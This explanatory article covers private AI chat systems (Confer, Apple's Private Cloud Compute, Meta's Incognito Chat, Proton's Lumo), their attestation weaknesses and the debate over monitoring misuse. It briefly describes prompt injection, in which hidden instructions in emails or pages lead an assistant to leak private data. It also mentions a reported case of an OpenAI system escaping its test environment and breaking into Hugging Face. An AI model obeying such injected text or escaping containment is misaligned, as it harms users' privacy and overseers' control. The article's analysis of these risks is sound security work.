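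Each of the four lessons comes from a high-severity flaw that Meta did fix:

- **Unmeasured configuration.** The host supplied a file of settings after the TEE had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could add a setting that made Linux load extra code, and the attestation would still look correct. Meta now allows only a fixed set of settings and restricts what they can contain.
- **Unmeasured hardware tables.** The host also gives the virtual machine a description of its hardware, in what are called ACPI tables. False tables could invent a device with access to protected memory. Meta's new start-up program checks them against a hash that is part of the measurement.
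- **Self-reported patch levels.** The client believed the firmware's own statement of its version, so hacked old firmware could pass for new. The client now compares the statement with AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't alter.
- **Replayed attestations.** The attestation contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could copy its key and attestation and impersonate it from any computer, indefinitely. Each attestation now includes a random number from the client.

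Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to repeat mistakes like these, so it is reasonable to ask the same questions about Confer. No evidence shows that Confer has any of these flaws, but its documentation answers few of the questions, and only a code review could answer the rest.

| Question for Confer | What its published design says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can the host supply settings that the measurement doesn't cover? | The measurement covers settings stored in the image. The notes don't list what the host supplies at start-up | Partly answered |
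| Does the measurement cover the hardware tables? | The notes don't mention them | Not answered |
| Does the client check the firmware's patch level against the manufacturer's certificate? | The notes mention only the measurements of the software | Not answered |
| Does each attestation include something new from the client? | The attestation vouches for the server's handshake key, but it is unclear how long the server keeps that key | Cannot be told |

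The question about patch levels matters most if Confer uses AMD processors. Even Meta's improved check would not stop Shen and Qin's attack on Milan chips.

An attestation can be replayed even if it is tied to a key. If the server keeps the same key for weeks, a thief who copies the key can use the old attestation for just as long. Reusing attestations saves the time needed to produce a new one for every connection. *OpenPcc*, for example, keeps one key for as long as a server runs and stores its attestations for reuse. Anyone able to inspect Confer's handshake could connect twice and compare the attestations. If they were identical, Confer would be reusing them. If they differed, a reviewer would still have to check whether they contained a value from the client.

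The auditors also found two problems in how WhatsApp used its transparency log. The client accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, and entries never expired, so an employee could bring back an old release with a known vulnerability. Meta fixed both problems, and entries for its server images now expire after three weeks. Confer doesn't say in its notes whether its client would refuse an outdated release. If it wouldn't, an old release could still pass every check in the handshake months after Confer had fixed its flaws.

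## Confer compared with Apple's, Meta's and Proton's systems

Apple announced its private inference system in June 2024, eighteen months before Confer launched. Meta built one for small WhatsApp features such as message summaries, and in May 2026 extended it to whole conversations with its assistant under the name Incognito Chat. In both systems, as in Confer, the user's device checks the server's software before sending a prompt. The three systems differ mainly in who controls the machines and how much outsiders can check.

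| | Confer | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Confer; hosting company not public | Apple, and since June 2026 also Google | Meta |
| Hardware | A TEE; the server image includes NVIDIA drivers, but the chip models are not public | Apple chips; at Google, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 |
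| What outsiders can verify | Server source code and measurements, but not the web client or the model | Compiled server software and part of the source code | Server software, for researchers Meta considers eligible, but not models or system prompts |
| Keys to stored chats | The user, through a passkey | No chats stored on the servers | No stored chats |
| Outside scrutiny | No known audit | An observer at the hardware checks, and rewards for researchers who find flaws | Two audits in 2025, before Incognito Chat existed |
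| Models | Open-weight models from other companies | Apple's own, developed with Google's Gemini technology | Meta's own Muse Spark |

Confer publishes the most source code of the three and has had the least outside scrutiny.

### How Apple deals with physical attacks

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. At first it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists five requirements. The servers must keep nothing after they reply. Technology must enforce the privacy promises, so that they don't depend on company policy. Apple's staff must have no special access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to confirm all of this. The servers therefore have no remote login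 or general-purpose logging.

Apple's threat model, unlike AMD's and Intel's, includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate only after these steps, and users' devices send data only to servers that have one.

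Apple also assumes that some attacks will succeed, and tries to keep attackers from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. A single-use credential proves that a request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, picks a small group of them without receiving the user's identity, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. An attacker who breaks into one server gets a small, random share of requests and can't direct a particular journalist's requests to that server.

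Confer has accounts and directs its own traffic, so it could send one person's prompts to a machine it had tampered with. It is not known to have a comparable protection. Like Apple, it could use anonymous credentials, giving each free account 20 a day to enforce the message limit without linking messages to accounts. It would also need an independent relay to hide IP addresses.

Confer is more open than Apple's PCC. Apple publishes the compiled software of every release but only part of the source code, and it may take up to 90 days to publish, so a release could handle requests for three months before outsiders see it. But Apple gives researchers a simulated server that runs on a Mac and pays them for important findings, so they have more reason to examine the system. Apple also uses the term "end-to-end encryption" more carefully. It says that "complete end-to-end encryption is not an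 option" for PCC and applies the term only to the connection between the device and the server.

In June 2026 Apple stopped running Private Cloud Compute only on its own hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding requests now go to Google's data centres, where they run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. This exposes Apple to attacks on TDX like DDRop, but Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a public ledger of every Google machine in the system. If devices reject machines that aren't on the ledger, a signing key taken from a second-hand server is useless. For components that could leak user data, chips from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so a forged Intel attestation is not enough.

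The arrangement also splits control between Google and Apple, since Google's employees can open the servers but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during the summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

### The agreement with Meta

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced an agreement to bring Confer's privacy technology to Meta AI. Confer can run only models that their makers release, whereas Meta trains its own leading models. Meta can also reach far more people than a small paid service. Marlinspike had a precedent in WhatsApp, which in 2016 finished turning on Signal's encryption for more than a billion users without requiring them to do anything.

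The doubts were mostly about Meta's motives. Meta earns its money from advertising, and the advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it would use people's AI chats to personalise advertisements. A private mode deprives Meta of that material. In the month of the agreement, Instagram confirmed that it would drop end-to-end encryption from direct messages, and it did so on 8 May. WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* notes that Meta had promised for years to make that encryption the default. Neither Marlinspike nor Meta gave WIRED further comment for its earlier article on the agreement.

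Meta said it made the Instagram decision because few people had turned encryption on. The law professors Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, add that some analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. Either reason could also lead Meta to withdraw Incognito Chat, its private AI chat, which is optional too and which police have similar reasons to dislike. The 2016 precedent is therefore weaker than it looks, because WhatsApp's encryption was on for everybody.

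### What Meta has released

Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. It handles only text, and a conversation disappears when the user leaves it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) found in August that Meta still described the feature as rolling out over the coming months. Meta also promised Side Chat, which would give users private advice about an ongoing WhatsApp conversation.

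Nothing public shows that Incognito Chat uses Confer's technology. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) doesn't mention Confer. It credits Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, months before Confer launched. The agreement may still have influenced Incognito Chat, or may produce results later, but Incognito Chat isn't evidence that it has produced any. Mark Zuckerberg called Meta's lab the first to deliver private AI. Confer launched five months before Incognito Chat, though it doesn't train its own models. Apple, which does train its own, released its private system before either.

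Green, who had advised Meta on Private Processing, told WIRED that for someone who wants to talk to an AI unobserved, "this will do the job". WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, compared the system to "running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode", though Meta also chooses the system's software.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical white paper that Meta last revised in October 2026, describes how outsiders can check that software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log of releases. The log also covers the identities of authorised servers, which addresses the 2025 auditors' finding that the client could not tell whether a chip was in Meta's possession. But Meta acknowledges that the log has no Merkle tree, the structure of linked hashes that lets anyone prove that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Users therefore have to trust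 Cloudflare to keep those entries unchanged.

The log's early record was poor. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 of its sections and found 30 still at their starting point and 10 not set up at all. That is hard to reconcile with the weekly server image releases Meta describes. It suggests that the log was not yet working as intended, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anybody's chats. The audits can't make up for this because they predate the chat product. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), for instance, covers message summarising.

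### Stored chats and Proton's Lumo

Incognito Chat can't resume a conversation from an earlier session. Within a session, the phone resends the earlier messages with each new prompt because the server stores nothing. Christakis and Swire say confidentiality requires giving up this history, a serious loss for people who use a chatbot throughout a long illness or a lawsuit. Confer mostly avoids the loss by keeping an encrypted history, though anyone who stole a user's passkey could read it. Cathcart says WhatsApp may eventually let users keep their chats too.

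Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, offers a chatbot called Lumo that can also store encrypted conversations. In the Ars Technica launch report, Goodin judged that the result for users was largely the same as with Confer. That judgment is reasonable for stored chats if only the user holds the key, but it doesn't follow for a prompt while the model is answering it.

Lumo has to decrypt that prompt somewhere. If it does so in the memory of an ordinary server, Proton's administrators can read it, and the user depends on Proton's promise not to. If it does so inside a TEE whose software the user's device has checked, Goodin's judgement holds for live prompts too. Checking whether the Lumo app requires an attestation before it sends a prompt would show which case applies. The archive's encryption wouldn't, because it is the same in both.

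### When an assistant acts

Green was confident in Incognito Chat, but not in what Apple announced a month later. In his June 2026 post about Siri, he accepts that private inference probably does prevent the provider from seeing users' data, but he objects that an assistant has to do more than inference to be useful.

He gives the example of an assistant that arranges a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to learn when the guests are free and that one of them has an allergy. The easiest way for it to find a restaurant is then to send a search engine everything it has gathered about the guests, which takes private facts out of the TEE even though the TEE has worked perfectly.

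Green worries that the assistant could send a user's data to three kinds of recipient. A company that runs both the assistant and the search engine has a commercial reason to let the assistant send detailed queries. A stranger can hide instructions in an email or web page that trick the assistant into sending out private data, an attack called prompt injection. A government can demand that the assistant report its user. Encryption doesn't prevent any of this, because the assistant itself sends the data.

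Confer is much less exposed than Siri because it holds what the user has typed into the chat, not years of messages and emails. Its web search still poses a smaller version of the problem, since a query about treatments, for example, may include the user's symptoms. Prompt injection is also possible if the model can read a malicious page and then search again with the conversation still in its context.

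Meta limits this leak to five queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, according to PPC Land's account of the March 2026 version of Meta's white paper. Meta does not link the queries to the user, who can see the exact search terms and turn searching off. Five full queries still total 500 characters, or about 80 words, which is enough for a name and a diagnosis. Confer has no known limit of this kind. One would be easy to add, and users could confirm it in the published source code.

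Green's objection would apply in full if Confer ever connected to its users' email or calendars. Assistants with broad access to a device can already get around good encryption. In November 2026, Reuters found that Meta's assistant could read Signal messages through Android notifications and Mac permissions, without having to connect to Signal (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*). Portnoy and Klosowski note more generally that encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone.

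### Misuse that the operator cannot see

An operator that can't read chats also can't notice when somebody uses them to plan a crime. This matters more for a chatbot than for a messenger like WhatsApp, because a chatbot's operator supplies one side of the conversation and so bears some responsibility for any help a dangerous user gets.

The best argument for monitoring is that some dangers show only over time. Software that checks one conversation at a time can miss a person who splits a forbidden request into harmless pieces, presents it as fiction or comes back every week sounding more violent. A human reviewer with access to the logs can notice the pattern and call the police. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, critics blamed OpenAI for not referring the case to the authorities, and in April victims' families and others sued the company. Nobody at Confer could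 have made such a referral. But the case also shows the limits of monitoring, since OpenAI could read the chats and still did not alert the authorities.

Marlinspike gave his answer in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 10 October 2026 and published on 25 November. Constantin reports that Marlinspike described current practice as scoring everything users do for "badness" and passing the worst to human reviewers. He called the result "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. He would rather monitor the models, with labs training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to test the general ones. Cowen mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it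 does.

Marlinspike's proposal addresses models that misbehave, but the case for monitoring is mainly about people who misuse models that work as intended. A model that explains a poison to a crime novelist and to a murderer behaves the same way both times. Testing could show that a model refuses the most dangerous requests from everyone, which would help, but it could not identify the murderer. Marlinspike seems willing to accept that. The introduction to his Conversations with Tyler interview lists among his views that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

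He could make a better argument for Confer in particular. Its models have open weights, so a determined criminal can run them unmonitored on a private computer, and monitoring Confer would mostly catch careless people. Meta can't make this argument for any model whose weights it hasn't released.

A middle way is to run the misuse checks inside the TEE. According to Christakis and Swire, the model in Incognito Chat is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can block others. The refusal leaves the TEE encrypted, like any other reply. According to Meta's white paper, the system also hides the size of the traffic to the classifiers, since this could reveal their results. A user can still report a conversation to Meta. Cathcart says the system declines or redirects certain questions, according to Quartz (2026).

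These checks can block an answer but can't alert anyone. The server keeps nothing between sessions, so a user who has been refused ten times can start a new conversation with no record of the refusals. Confer's stored history doesn't change this by itself, because the server can read only what the user's device sends.

Somebody could change a check inside the TEE to report users instead of refusing their requests, which would make it the informer that Green warns about. Confer's published code is an advantage here, because anyone could confirm that a check only refuses requests, and a version that reported users would need a new, public measurement. Meta keeps its models private, so outsiders can see that a classifier has changed but not what it now detects. But publishing a classifier also helps attackers, who can practise on their own copy until they find wording that gets through.

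Companies also have a self-interested reason to prefer not knowing what users' chats contain. Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits against chatbot makers often depend on what the company knew, and that careful monitoring produces evidence plaintiffs can use. A company that can't read chats can be accused only of failing to foresee the harm. They conclude that regulators would have to examine how such a company designs its refusals, because there would be no conversations to review.

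Christakis and Swire note that investigators still have location records, device data and cloud backups. With Confer, they may also get the conversations, since they can open the whole stored history from a suspect's unlocked phone.
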